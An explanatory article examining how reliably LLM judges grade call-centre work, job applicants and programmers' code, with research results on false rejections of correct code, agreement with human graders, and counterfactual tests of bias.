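McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, puts the accuracy of automated call grading at about 90 per cent. Level AI, which sells call-grading software, advertises that its model can evaluate "over 90%" of the standards on a typical scorecard. Level AI's figure measures how many of the questions the software can attempt, not how accurately it answers them. It would be just as high if half of the answers were wrong.

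McKinsey's figure may well be true. It is within the range that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found, though their firm also sells such software. To make much use of the figure, a buyer needs to know how many calls were in the test, who chose them and what share were failures. The buyer also needs to know who wrote the reference answers, and whether that person had already seen the software's grades. Two people should have graded at least some of the calls independently, to show how much agreement was possible.

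Employers can also ask whether the supplier adjusted its questions on the same calls it used for the test. Level AI lets customers "test, tune, and automate" the accuracy of their scoring, which is sensible, but rewording a question until the answers match will overstate the agreement on those calls. In the creativity study, Globerson and colleagues used 100 students' submissions to improve the instructions and a separate 180 to measure agreement. An employer could split its own calls in the same way, and the result would be more useful to it than any published average.

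### When the experts disagree

If two experts often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, or the question has no single right answer. Either way, an AI grader that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other has met a low standard. People often call agreement between human graders a ceiling because it seems odd to expect more from software.

It isn't quite a ceiling, as a small calculation shows. In this example, each question has a true yes-or-no answer, half of the true answers are yes, and expert A is right 85 per cent of the time. The table compares A's answers with those of three other graders.

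| Compared with expert A | How often right | Agreement with A | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert, who makes different mistakes | 85% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| A judge that is always right | 100% | 85% | 0.70 |
| A judge that copies A exactly | 85% | 100% | 1.00 |

The perfect judge agrees with A more than the second expert does, so software can exceed the supposed ceiling set by human agreement by being better than people. But a judge that has merely learned A's mistakes agrees with A even more, so a test of agreement would rank it above the perfect judge.

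The two experts' kappa of 0.49 is within the range that Globerson and colleagues found for their own expert raters. If their AI judge's mistakes were unrelated to the raters' mistakes, the judge was probably about as good as one more rater, which would be useful. But if it had learned to make the same mistakes as the raters, it was worse than its kappa suggests.

Han and colleagues found the same puzzle in a more clear-cut task, grading AI-written answers to factual questions. Three people graded each of 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between them was 0.80. Of the 54 LLM judges tested, 4 agreed with the people noticeably more than the people agreed with one another. The researchers say this could mean that those judges are more reliable or that they oversimplify the grading of difficult answers, but agreement figures can't show which is true.

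People and LLM judges are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a call handler warmly and clearly gives a client wrong advice about a debt. A quality checker who isn't a probate lawyer passes the call, and so does the judge. The firm records another agreement, although both missed the error. In the Polish examination, even the committee at first found the best scripts convincing because they were so well written. Its members were experts in procurement law, so they could see the errors when they read the scripts closely. A supervisor with a few minutes per call may never check closely enough to find such errors.

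Sometimes the reference answers come partly from software. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), which examines automated job interviews, uses invented interviews and reference annotations prepared with AI help. Using such material makes research cheaper and easier to share, but a judge that matches the annotations may be reproducing another model's errors.

The choice of reference verdicts can change which AI grader performs better. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) tested freely available models as graders of Japanese graduates' job applications, using several sets of reference verdicts. Its system did better than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with one set and slightly worse with the others. An employer that picks a supplier by agreement with one senior recruiter is partly choosing a grader that shares that recruiter's taste.

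Using a panel reduces the effect of mistakes peculiar to one person. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compares both LLM judges and individual human graders with the consensus of outside experts on 744 pieces of written work, which is fairer than treating one person's marks as the truth. But a panel doesn't remove mistakes that all its members share, such as a belief that long answers show more thought.

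### Questions with an answer that someone can check

An objective rubric item, such as whether the call handler asked for a postcode, can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A subjective item, such as whether the handler showed empathy, depends on the grader's opinion. If two graders disagree about the postcode, replaying the call will show which one made a mistake, but they may disagree about empathy even when both have listened carefully.

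For objective items, an employer can skip the human grader and compare the AI judge with the facts, for example by checking the client database to see whether the handler updated a client's address. For subjective items, agreement with a panel may be the best available check on the grading itself, but the panel's own kappa should appear next to the judge's. If experienced supervisors reach a kappa of only 0.3 with each other, the item probably shouldn't affect anybody's pay, whether a person or an AI grades it.

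The Polish study partly supports the natural assumption that LLM judges do well on objective items and badly on subjective ones. Before the examination, Karp and colleagues tested models on simple procedural questions about 101 real appeals, such as whether the right public body had been notified. GPT-4o averaged almost 98 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, though some were easy to get right by guessing because only 4 per cent of the appeals were late.

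But in the examination the same model was badly wrong about legal provisions, even though whether an article of law exists is a matter of fact. On language and style, which are much more subjective, it gave each script 8 points out of 10, while the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The model did well when the answer was in the text but badly when the answer required expertise. An LLM judge can probably tell from the transcript of a probate call whether the handler explained the fees. It is much harder to tell from the transcript whether the explanation was correct, though that question is just as objective.

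An overall average doesn't show this difference. If a judge agrees with supervisors on 98 per cent of scores for 40 simple items and 60 per cent for 10 difficult ones, its overall agreement is just over 90 per cent. The difficult items may include most of what the employer cares about, so the employer should ask for agreement figures for each item.

### From agreement to results

Even complete agreement with human graders can't make up for a deficient rubric. To find out whether high scores correspond to good work, the employer has to look at what happened afterwards, such as whether the call solved the problem, whether the customer stayed, or whether the new employee is still there and doing well.

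Globerson and colleagues say that comparing scores with outside measures of performance may be the most compelling evidence of validity, but that collecting reports from managers or teachers is "largely impractical" because of time and privacy. Instead, they had a language model play a participant with a set level of skill and checked whether the judge could recover that level. This shows that the system is consistent with itself, but an AI model playing a mediocre team member may behave quite differently from a real one.

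Employers are better placed than outside researchers to check this, because they already keep many of these records. A probate firm could take 400 routine phone enquiries, half with high scores and half with low, and count how many clients rang back about the same problem within a week. If 30 clients in each half rang back, the score does not indicate whether the handler solved the problem. If 20 rang back in the high-scoring half and 50 in the low-scoring half, the score is quite informative. The comparison is fair only if the enquiries in both halves are equally difficult.

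Published comparisons of this sort are hard to find for LLMs that grade calls. Some items could still be useful even if the result were poor. For example, a firm might require an identity check to protect clients from fraud, although the check does nothing to reduce repeat calls.

### An experiment with 70,000 applications

The best-known study to follow an AI hiring tool through to results examines interviewing, not scoring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and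 analytical skills.

Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, scored it and made every hiring decision. The AI only asked the questions.

In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group, a rise of 12 per cent. The company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to lead to worse results. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. Much of that came from the extra offers, but there was no sign that the recruiters were hiring worse people. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to last the month.

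Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews gave recruiters better information. The AI interviews covered more topics on average, and applicants spoke in ways that were associated with job offers in the human interviews. But recruiters also gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, and relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the gain may therefore come from a change in how recruiters weighed the evidence.

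Staying for a month is a modest sign of success, though a later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in new hires' productivity. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, the experiment "does not validate autonomous selection across occupations". The experiment didn't test whether an LLM judge can pick good employees, so a supplier that cites it as proof of that is misusing it.

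The design is still worth copying. An employer could randomly assign each vacancy a shortlist ranked by either an LLM judge or recruiters, then follow the people hired from each type of shortlist for a year.

### Screening scores and later performance

Studies that compare an LLM judge's scores with how people later perform in a job are also hard to find, and the closest ones give weak or indirect support. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that interviews people to assess their personality. It found "some support" that language models' scores predict work-related outcomes beyond what people's own answers to a personality questionnaire predict.

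The evidence is firmer for an older kind of software, which uses machine learning to score recorded interviews. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* tested such scores in five organisations and found an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of performance, before any statistical correction. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an applicant in the top half by score would have about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half by performance, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated to performance. That improvement could be worth a lot to an employer over thousands of hires, but a score is a poor basis for telling any one applicant that they would have been bad at the job.

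*Better Together* (2025) reports experiments in which an AI interview tested applicants' technical skills, including web programming. In one experiment, about 21 per cent of those who finished the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but got the lowest possible rating for it, which suggests that some had exaggerated their skills.

Five months later, 41 per cent of shortlisted candidates reported a new job, compared with 23 per cent of people who had passed the AI interview and 21 per cent of those who had failed it. The AI's verdict alone therefore made almost no difference to whether people reported a new job. The study did not observe how long people stayed in their jobs or how productive they were, so the result neither supports nor refutes the AI's ratings of skill.

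Firms that have the missing evidence rarely share it because, as Xu and colleagues point out, they treat applications and the decisions on them as confidential. Their records also leave out the people they turned away, and few employers would take applicants regardless of their scores, as the wartime pilot programme did. A cheaper version would be to hire a random few of the applicants who fall just below the judge's cut-off and compare their work with that of people who only just passed. If the two groups' work is equally good after a year, the firm has been rejecting people who would have done as well as those it hired.

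## Judging programmers' work

Code should be the easiest kind of work to grade for correctness, because an employer can run it to see whether it works. But a correct change can still be bad if colleagues can't read it or safely alter it later. And a programmer can submit correct, readable changes all year and still perform badly, for example by taking only the easy tasks. An LLM judge will score correctness, code quality and overall performance, and a dashboard can display all three as percentages, but most of the careful research is about correctness.

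### Whether a change is correct

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs came from three benchmarks (public collections of programming exercises), and each exercise had a correct program and a version with a bug. The models couldn't run the code. Jin and Chen asked for either a bare yes or no, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program.

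Models usually rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 73 per cent when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Across all the models and benchmarks, false fails rose from an average of 42 per cent to 61 per cent, while false passes fell from 11.5 to 7.9 per cent. Almost half of the wrongful rejections that came with reasons cited faulty logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14 per cent cited a requirement that was not in the task.

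No employer could use a judge that rejects most correct work. But the false-fail rate is only as reliable as the answer key used to measure it, which had serious faults.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and audited the answer key. The largest benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came with test code that defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 with bugs. The benchmark's 533 programs labeled correct were 91 programs repeated about six times each, so one faulty program could count against a judge several times. Farrag kept one copy of each program, ran it against the strongest public tests available, and removed programs whose results contradicted their labels or that the tests couldn't assess.

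Tests miss some defects, however. Farrag then examined all 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix, trying inputs suggested by the models' objections and by the requirements. This and some other checks exposed defects in 79 programs that had survived the audit. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The key had counted a judge as wrong for correctly rejecting this program.

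| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original key | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original key | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the search for hidden defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The bottom two rows also include Java programs, so the comparison isn't exact. The newer models probably explain much of the drop between the top two rows, though other parts of the set-up changed too. The final figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched hardest among programs that a model had rejected and so probably missed some defects in programs that every model accepted. The figures also depend on what counts as correct. Twenty-nine programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as when a number grows too large to store in the usual way.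 Counting those as correct raises the rates to 5.0 and 8.7 per cent. An employer would have to make the same decision about its own code, preferably before grading anyone's work.

Jin and Chen were therefore right about the direction of the effect, but for current models on short programs it is much smaller than they found. Farrag uses the corrected rates to estimate what a team could expect from 100 submissions, 10 of which have bugs.

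| Out of 100 submissions | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Bugs that the explanation identifies | not requested | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | not requested | 9.2 |

A programmer who wants help would probably accept two more false alarms in return for nine working repairs. In one review, Claude Haiku showed that a function for finding the greatest common divisor of 35 and 21 would call itself for ever with the same two numbers, and then corrected the faulty line, which is more useful than a bare rejection. But if an employer counts rejections in appraisals, those two false alarms go on programmers' records, and about 35 per cent of all rejections would be wrong. It might be better to ask for a verdict first and for a diagnosis only after a rejection, though Farrag notes that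 nobody has tested this.

Programmers also can't safely apply the judge's proposed fixes without checking them. Of 121 fixes proposed for correct programs that the judge had rejected, 35 failed the tests or didn't run.

The choice of model matters more than the wording of the request. After the audit, but before the search for hidden defects, the share of correct programs that models rejected when asked only for a verdict ranged from 1.9 per cent for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6 per cent of the correct programs, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 per cent.

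A judge that can run code may still not test the program it was given. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, permission to run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. It caught every bug, but rejected 18 per cent of the programs that the audit had left as correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own fix, not the submitted program. An employer would do better to run the submitted program. Jin and Chen suggest running the judge's fix alongside it, and overturning the rejection if the two behave alike or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, this removed 62 of 195 false rejections, but let through 11 buggy programs that the models had caught.

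All these programs are short and self-contained, and each comes with a written requirement, whereas a change at work may touch a dozen files and come with one vague sentence about its purpose. False-fail rates are also not low for every kind of code. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The models rejected from 2 to 59 per cent of the correct designs.

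### Correct code that people wrote

AI judges may be harder on code written by people than on code written by models. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, all now old, judge functions written by people and by the models themselves. On average, the judges rejected 37 per cent of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed their tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge overall, rejected 47 per cent. By contrast, the judges tended to overrate code written by models.

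The contrast arises partly because all of the human-written functions were correct, so a judge could only underrate them, whereas many of the AI-written functions had failed their tests and could be overrated. Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo judged 72 per cent of all correct Java functions to be correct but only 53 per cent of the human-written ones, so it must have accepted correct AI-written functions more often. Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because models are more likely to solve the easy exercises, while the human solutions also cover the hard ones.

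Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. GPT-4-turbo's judgments did depend partly on how a program looked. The researchers took correct functions that it had already passed and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21 per cent of the rewritten Java functions and 36 per cent of the Python ones. It also rejected at least 88 per cent of versions with a planted bug, so its judgments partly reflected what the code did.

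Newer models wrongly reject human code much less often. People wrote most of the reference solutions in Farrag's benchmarks, and the models rejected only 3.7 per cent of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict. But Farrag didn't test correct AI-written programs, so current models could still judge human code more strictly than AI-written code. An employer could check by having a model grade correct solutions of both kinds to the same tasks.

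### Whether a change is good

Most firms want code that their staff can still understand in two years. This quality is harder to study because there is no test for it, so researchers compare AI graders' scores with developers' opinions.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen AI judges would make the same choices as developers. While working, each developer had seen two AI-written pieces of code and picked one. The choices came from three settings: code that completes what the developer is typing, edits that the developer asked for, and answers in a chat. The best judge in each setting matched the developer 68 per cent of the time on completions, 56 per cent on edits and 67 per cent on chat answers, where random choice would give 50. These figures overstate how well the judges matched developers, because they leave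 out cases in which a judge changed its choice when the two pieces of code swapped places.

Human annotators didn't always agree with the developers either, so some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. In a sample of 30 pairs per setting, the annotators' majority view matched the developer's choice on 83 per cent of completions, 67 per cent of edits and 70 per cent of chat answers.

To explain the rest, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities such as clarity and error handling, and had a model mark which piece of code in each pair had more of each quality. They then estimated how much weight the developers and the judges each gave these qualities. This is close to comparing f with g in Baker's model, with developers standing in for the employer. Eight of the gaps between developers and judges were too large to put down to chance. On completions, the judges gave too much weight to sound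 logic and too little to explicit, clear code. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat they favoured long explanations, while developers preferred answers that fitted their particular problem.

A gap like this doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the developer chose an edit with more comments and less protection against errors, while the judge chose the other edit. A bank's head of engineering might well agree with the judge. The developers were also choosing code for their own immediate use, and the colleagues who would maintain it later weren't consulted. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

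Crupi and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on a narrower task, judging the short descriptions that tell the next programmer what a function does. The model agreed moderately well with people about whether a description covered what the code did, scoring 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python on a scale that works like kappa. It agreed less about whether a description was easy to read, scoring 0.29 for Java and 0.44 for Python.

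A judge can also respond to what somebody writes about the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) showed three judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one right and one wrong, and varied only a note describing each answer. The study measures correctness, but the notes resemble what a programmer might write to describe any change. One judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was more likely to pick the first program when a note called it a refined revision, whether or not the program was right. The note raised the model's accuracy from 61 to 87 per cent when the right program came first, and cut it from 44 to 17 per cent when the wrong one did.

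The effect on OpenAI's GPT is harder to interpret because the researchers attached the favourable note only to the right answer. Calling that answer refined raised accuracy on writing code from 80 to 89 per cent, which might reflect the same credulity. But on a task about software tests, crediting the right answer to a well-known model cut accuracy from 77 to 63 per cent, so an employer can't assume that praise always helps. The employer could give the judge the original request for the change instead of the programmer's account of it.

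*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes software at Meta that comments on problems in code, such as duplicated logic, poor readability and weak error handling. One model based on Meta's Llama proposes problems, and another scores each proposal so that the software can discard the doubtful ones. Meta gave the software to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60 per cent of their thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes were positive. On a balanced set of 200 earlier reviews, the scoring model matched the developers' votes 62 per cent of the time, again not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

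In testing, 78.2 per cent of the system's comments matched a problem that engineers had agreed on, but the system found only 1.2 per cent of those problems. Going by the paper's other results, the test set held about 190 agreed problems, so the system found two or three per run, and the 78.2 per cent rests on very few comments. Wong and colleagues deliberately accepted that the system would miss most problems, because developers wanted valid comments and didn't mind omissions. That is sensible for advice but would make the system useless for grading, because a change with no comments might contain any number of problems. Meta uses the system to review changes, not to grade engineers, and another employer that copied it should do the same.

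### From changes to a programmer

Attempts to measure programmers from their code predate LLM judges. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical model that reads a commit (a saved set of changes) and predicts how experts would evaluate it. Its predictions correlated at 0.82 with the experts' estimates of coding time and 0.86 with their estimates for the whole implementation. The researchers proposed the model as a supplement to human review that would provide assessments reviewers tend to skip.

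A rival, BlueOptima, soon pointed out in its *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* (2024) that the experts had rated only 70 commits, all in Java, out of the 1.73 million the researchers had collected. Nobody compared the ten experts' time estimates with records of the time spent, so the experts could have agreed with each other and still been wrong.

The critique also reports how consistently the experts rated each commit, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistency was about 0.8 for coding time but only 0.52 for maintainability. Both figures are for the average of all ten experts' ratings, which is much more reliable than one expert's rating. By the standard formula, 0.52 for ten raters corresponds to about 0.10 for a single rater. If that is typical, one senior engineer's maintainability rating predicts another's very poorly.

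BlueOptima sells its own scoring system, which calculates each developer's "coding effort" from up to 36 measures of every change. It says companies around the world use its figures to manage billions of dollars of software spending. It explains the method only to paying customers and keeps the core calculations secret, partly because people might game them. Its main criticisms of the Stanford researchers seem fair to me, but outsiders can't test its scores in the same way.

 

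Even a perfect estimate of coding time would be a poor measure of a programmer's value. A programmer who spends a week tracing a fault to a single line will submit a change that looks like five minutes' work, and one who talks a customer out of a needless feature will submit no code for it. Adding up the estimated hours measures how much code a person produced, which may be more than the employer wanted.

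Adding up verdicts on correctness doesn't produce a fair score either, even when the judge is as good as the ones Farrag tested. If two programmers submit only correct changes, one 200 a year and the other 40, a judge that wrongly fails 6 per cent will on average fail 12 of the first programmer's changes and about 2 of the second's.

| | 200 correct changes | 40 correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false fails | 12 | 2.4 |
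| Chance of five or more false fails | 99% | 9% |
| Chance that at least 10% of changes fail | 2% | 22% |

If the manager speaks to anyone who gets five rejections in a year, the programmer with 200 changes will almost certainly be spoken to, and the other probably won't. Using percentages instead removes that unfairness but creates another, because the programmer with 40 changes has about a one-in-five chance of a failure rate of 10 per cent or more purely through bad luck. That programmer may not be doing less work, since some people submit a few large changes and others many small ones.

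Suppose a careful programmer submits 200 changes, 2 of them with bugs, and a careless programmer submits 200 with bugs in 20. An AI judge that catches 99 per cent of bugs will reject about 14 of the careful programmer's changes, 12 of them wrongly, and about 31 of the careless programmer's. The careless programmer has ten times as many bugs but only about twice as many rejections.

This arithmetic assumes that false fails are independent of each other, which is probably too optimistic. When Farrag's models judged 167 rejected programs a second time, they passed only 28. Some of the others may have had real defects, but the result suggests that a rejection often depends on something in the program and will happen again. If the cause is a habit, such as an unusual but sound way of writing loops, the same programmer will get false fails all year. An employer that wants to count rejections should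 have someone confirm each one first. For the careful programmer, that means about 14 checks a year, which is little work compared with the harm of a wrong appraisal.

### Whose work the score describes

When an AI tool writes most of a code change, the score partly measures the tool. The programmer's part is to decide what to ask for, check the result and perhaps discard some of it. Suppose one programmer submits the tool's first draft, which happens to be sound, without reading it. Another finds subtle faults in three drafts and submits the fourth. If the two submissions are equally good, an LLM judge should give them the same score, although only the second programmer can be trusted with the next change.

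Measures of output have a worse problem. If a tool takes ten minutes to write a change that experts would expect to take six hours, a model like the one Denisov-Blanch and colleagues built may credit the programmer with six hours of work. A team with a better tool would then seem to have better programmers.

Finished code may not show whether a person or a tool wrote it. BlueOptima argues in an article that a commit gives "no reliable signal" of how much of it was automated, because modern editors mix typing with suggested completions. Yet the same article advertises a BlueOptima feature that flags machine-generated code. Detection might work for files written entirely by a tool and fail for mixed ones, but that is too uncertain a basis for anyone's pay. BlueOptima recommends using logs from the programmer's editor, which would show more but would also let the employer watch people work minute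 by minute.

Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo slightly favoured its own code when judging, but the effect was negligible and the other judges showed no such bias. The apparent penalty for human-written code was much larger. If it persists in current judges, a programmer who writes code by hand could score lower than a colleague who gets the same result with an AI tool.

Who wrote a change hardly matters when deciding whether to accept it, because a bug does the same damage whatever its source, and the person who submits the change can reasonably be held responsible for it. To set pay, however, an employer needs to know what the programmer contributed, and much of that doesn't appear in the code. A manager can learn some of it by asking the programmer to explain why a change works, what could break it and which of the coding tool's suggestions they rejected.

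## Bias: scores that move when the work does not

Bias is a systematic change in scores caused by something that should not count, such as a name, an accent or a style of writing. The older models that Crupi and colleagues tested often marked correct human-written programs as wrong. If they did so because the code looked human-written, they were biased.

The most direct check is a counterfactual test, which changes one irrelevant detail in a piece of work and compares the scores before and after. For example, an employer can copy a call transcript, change the call handler's name from Michael to Michelle and "sir" to "madam", and have the LLM judge grade both versions. The call is handled identically in both, so the handling can't explain a difference in scores.

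*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) develops such tests as a form of software testing. They don't need an answer key, because the tester only has to know that the two verdicts should match. They are therefore useful for questions about empathy, on which experienced supervisors often disagree.

Random error can also change a score when the work stays the same. A judge may pass a call transcript once and fail the identical transcript later, so some of the verdicts on Michael and Michelle would differ even if names had no effect. Random error mostly averages out over hundreds of calls, but bias keeps shifting the same people's scores in the same direction.

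A real difference in the work can also look like bias. Suppose the women in a probate firm average 76 per cent and the men 82, but the women take more of the harder calls, those about disputed estates. The judge may still have graded every call correctly. Auditors often compare groups' pass rates with measures such as the impact ratio, but a low rate could come from a harsh judge or a harder set of calls. A counterfactual test separates the two because the judge grades the same call twice, with only the worker's apparent gender changed.

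### Altering 3,000 calls

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on 3,000 transcripts of real calls, which came from 12 industries and averaged about 20 minutes. Eighteen models answered questions from a set of 30, such as whether the call handler had resolved the problem or listened actively. The correct answers were split evenly between yes and no.

The researchers varied 13 things. Four were the call handler's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. Five were background information: the handler's past scores, old coaching notes, the handler's job title and length of service, the customer's status, and trivia such as the time and the weather. The other four were aspects of how the handler spoke: directness, politeness, formality and intensity of sympathy.

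The researchers changed names, pronouns and polite phrases by having a language model find the relevant lines, then rewriting only those. They inserted new phrases, such as "Inshallah" or a remark about a screen reader, to test for disability bias and in some of the tests for ethnicity and religion. They put background information in a header above an unchanged transcript.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each rewritten call with the original and rejected any whose meaning had changed. It rejected 16 per cent of the versions with ethnic cues in the speech and 20 per cent of those with religious cues, and the researchers retried each of these up to three times. People then checked the versions with these cues that had passed and judged that 98 per cent kept the original meaning.

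The first of the study's two metrics is the counterfactual flip rate:

CFR = (1/PN) Σ 1[Yᵢ(c) ≠ Yᵢ(c′)]

N is the number of transcripts. P is the number of possible pairs of versions of each transcript, which is 1 for two genders and 15 for six ethnic groups. Yᵢ(c) is the verdict on transcript i in version c, and the bracket equals 1 if two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The sum runs over every pair for every transcript, so the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdicts differ.

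The second metric, the mean absolute score difference, does the same for scores from 0 to 100:

MASD = (1/PN) Σ |sᵢ(c) − sᵢ(c′)|

Here s is the judge's confidence in its verdict, its score for the handler's strengths, or its score for how little the handler needs to improve.

Average flip rates across all the alterations ranged from 5.4 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The researchers repeated the test with eight of the models on 1,200 calls written by software. The table gives average flip rates for some of the alterations.

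| What changed | Real calls, 18 models | Synthetic calls, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Ethnicity, by name and cues in speech | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Religion, by name and cues in speech | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Formality | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| Customer's status | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Handler's past scores | 9.0% | 5.5% |
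| Old coaching notes | 16.4% | 12.3% |

Old coaching notes had the largest effect on both sets of calls. On the real calls, they also changed the improvement score by an average of 26 points out of 100, although the calls were the same. A supervisor who reads "needs more empathy" before listening to a call would probably hear a lack of empathy too. With software, the bias could repeat from call to call if a bad score led to a critical note, and the judge then received that note with the next call and scored it lower as well. An employer can prevent this by not giving the judge the notes.

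Cues in speech changed more verdicts than names alone. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this to mean that models avoid bias when the signal is obvious but not when it is subtle. That may be right, but the cues also add words that a name swap does not. In one example, a white call handler's truncated "how" becomes "howdy folks, how's it going?", and the instructions for creating a South Asian handler suggest a remark about drinking chai that morning. A supervisor might find either remark unprofessional, whoever made it. A better control would be an equally long aside with no ethnic meaning, such as a remark about coffee.

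An employer can't assume that an accurate model is also fair. Four of the models had accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent, but their flip rates ranged from 6.3 to 10.9 per cent. Larger models generally did better, though the ranking depends on which calls are used. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate on the real calls, but its published rates for the synthetic calls average 9.8 per cent, the second highest of the eight models.

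### Telling the judge to be fair

The researchers also instructed eight models to ignore identity, background information and style. Flip rates fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, though one model's rose slightly. The researchers call the improvement modest, but Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate fell by nearly half, down 2.5 points from 5.4%.

Some of that gain may come from the judge answering "no" more often rather than judging more fairly, because the new instructions also told it to answer "no" whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence. A judge that failed every call, for example, would have a flip rate of zero. To know whether the instructions helped, an employer would also need to see how accurate the judge was with them.

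Removing the information is safer than asking a model to ignore it. Software can replace the handler's name with "the call handler" before the transcript reaches the model, and past scores and the customer's status can be left out. Cues in ordinary speech are much harder to remove without changing what was said.

The real transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The results don't promote the scoring that Observe.AI sells, but the firm chose which models, questions and alterations to include. In a post on its website, *Mitigating Bias in AI Call Summaries*, the same three people warn that an AI summary can be factually correct and still distort a call's tone or key details. A manager who checks a disputed score by reading the summary could therefore be misled by a second bias.

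### What a flip rate leaves out

Some verdicts change even when the transcript does not, so a flip rate of 6.8 per cent for gender may overstate gender bias. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had the models grade unaltered transcripts more than once, and verdicts changed 3.8 per cent of the time on average. They treat flips above that level as a sign of unfairness. This inconsistency accounts for most of DeepSeek-R1's flips, since its verdicts changed 10.9 per cent of the time after an alteration and 9.0 per cent of the time without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers describe as consistent but biased, never changed its verdict on an unaltered call but did so in 10.6 per cent of altered pairs.

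Repeat grading, however, is too easy a comparison. Most of the models ran on a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer to the same text every time, but they might still change their answer if a comma moved. Haiku's perfect record shows only that it scores identical text consistently, so its 10.6 per cent could come from sensitivity to small edits rather than prejudice. A fairer baseline would be a meaningless edit of the same size, such as changing Michael to Matthew.

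On the synthetic calls, changing the header of trivia about each call flipped 6.9 per cent of verdicts, slightly more than changing the handler's gender and clearly more than using a name that suggested another ethnicity or religion. The header is only a rough baseline, because it is a different kind of alteration from a name, but the comparison gives little reason to think that names affected the verdicts more than trivia did. Old coaching notes had a larger effect, flipping 12.3 per cent.

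A judge with an unremarkable flip rate can still be badly biased, because the flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the flips. Suppose an employer uses a judge to grade 1,000 calls twice, once with Michael's name and once with Michelle's, and 68 verdicts flip, a rate of 6.8 per cent. If 34 calls pass only as Michael's and 34 only as Michelle's, the two have the same pass rate. If 60 pass only as Michael's and 8 only as Michelle's, his pass rate is 5.2 percentage points higher for the same work.

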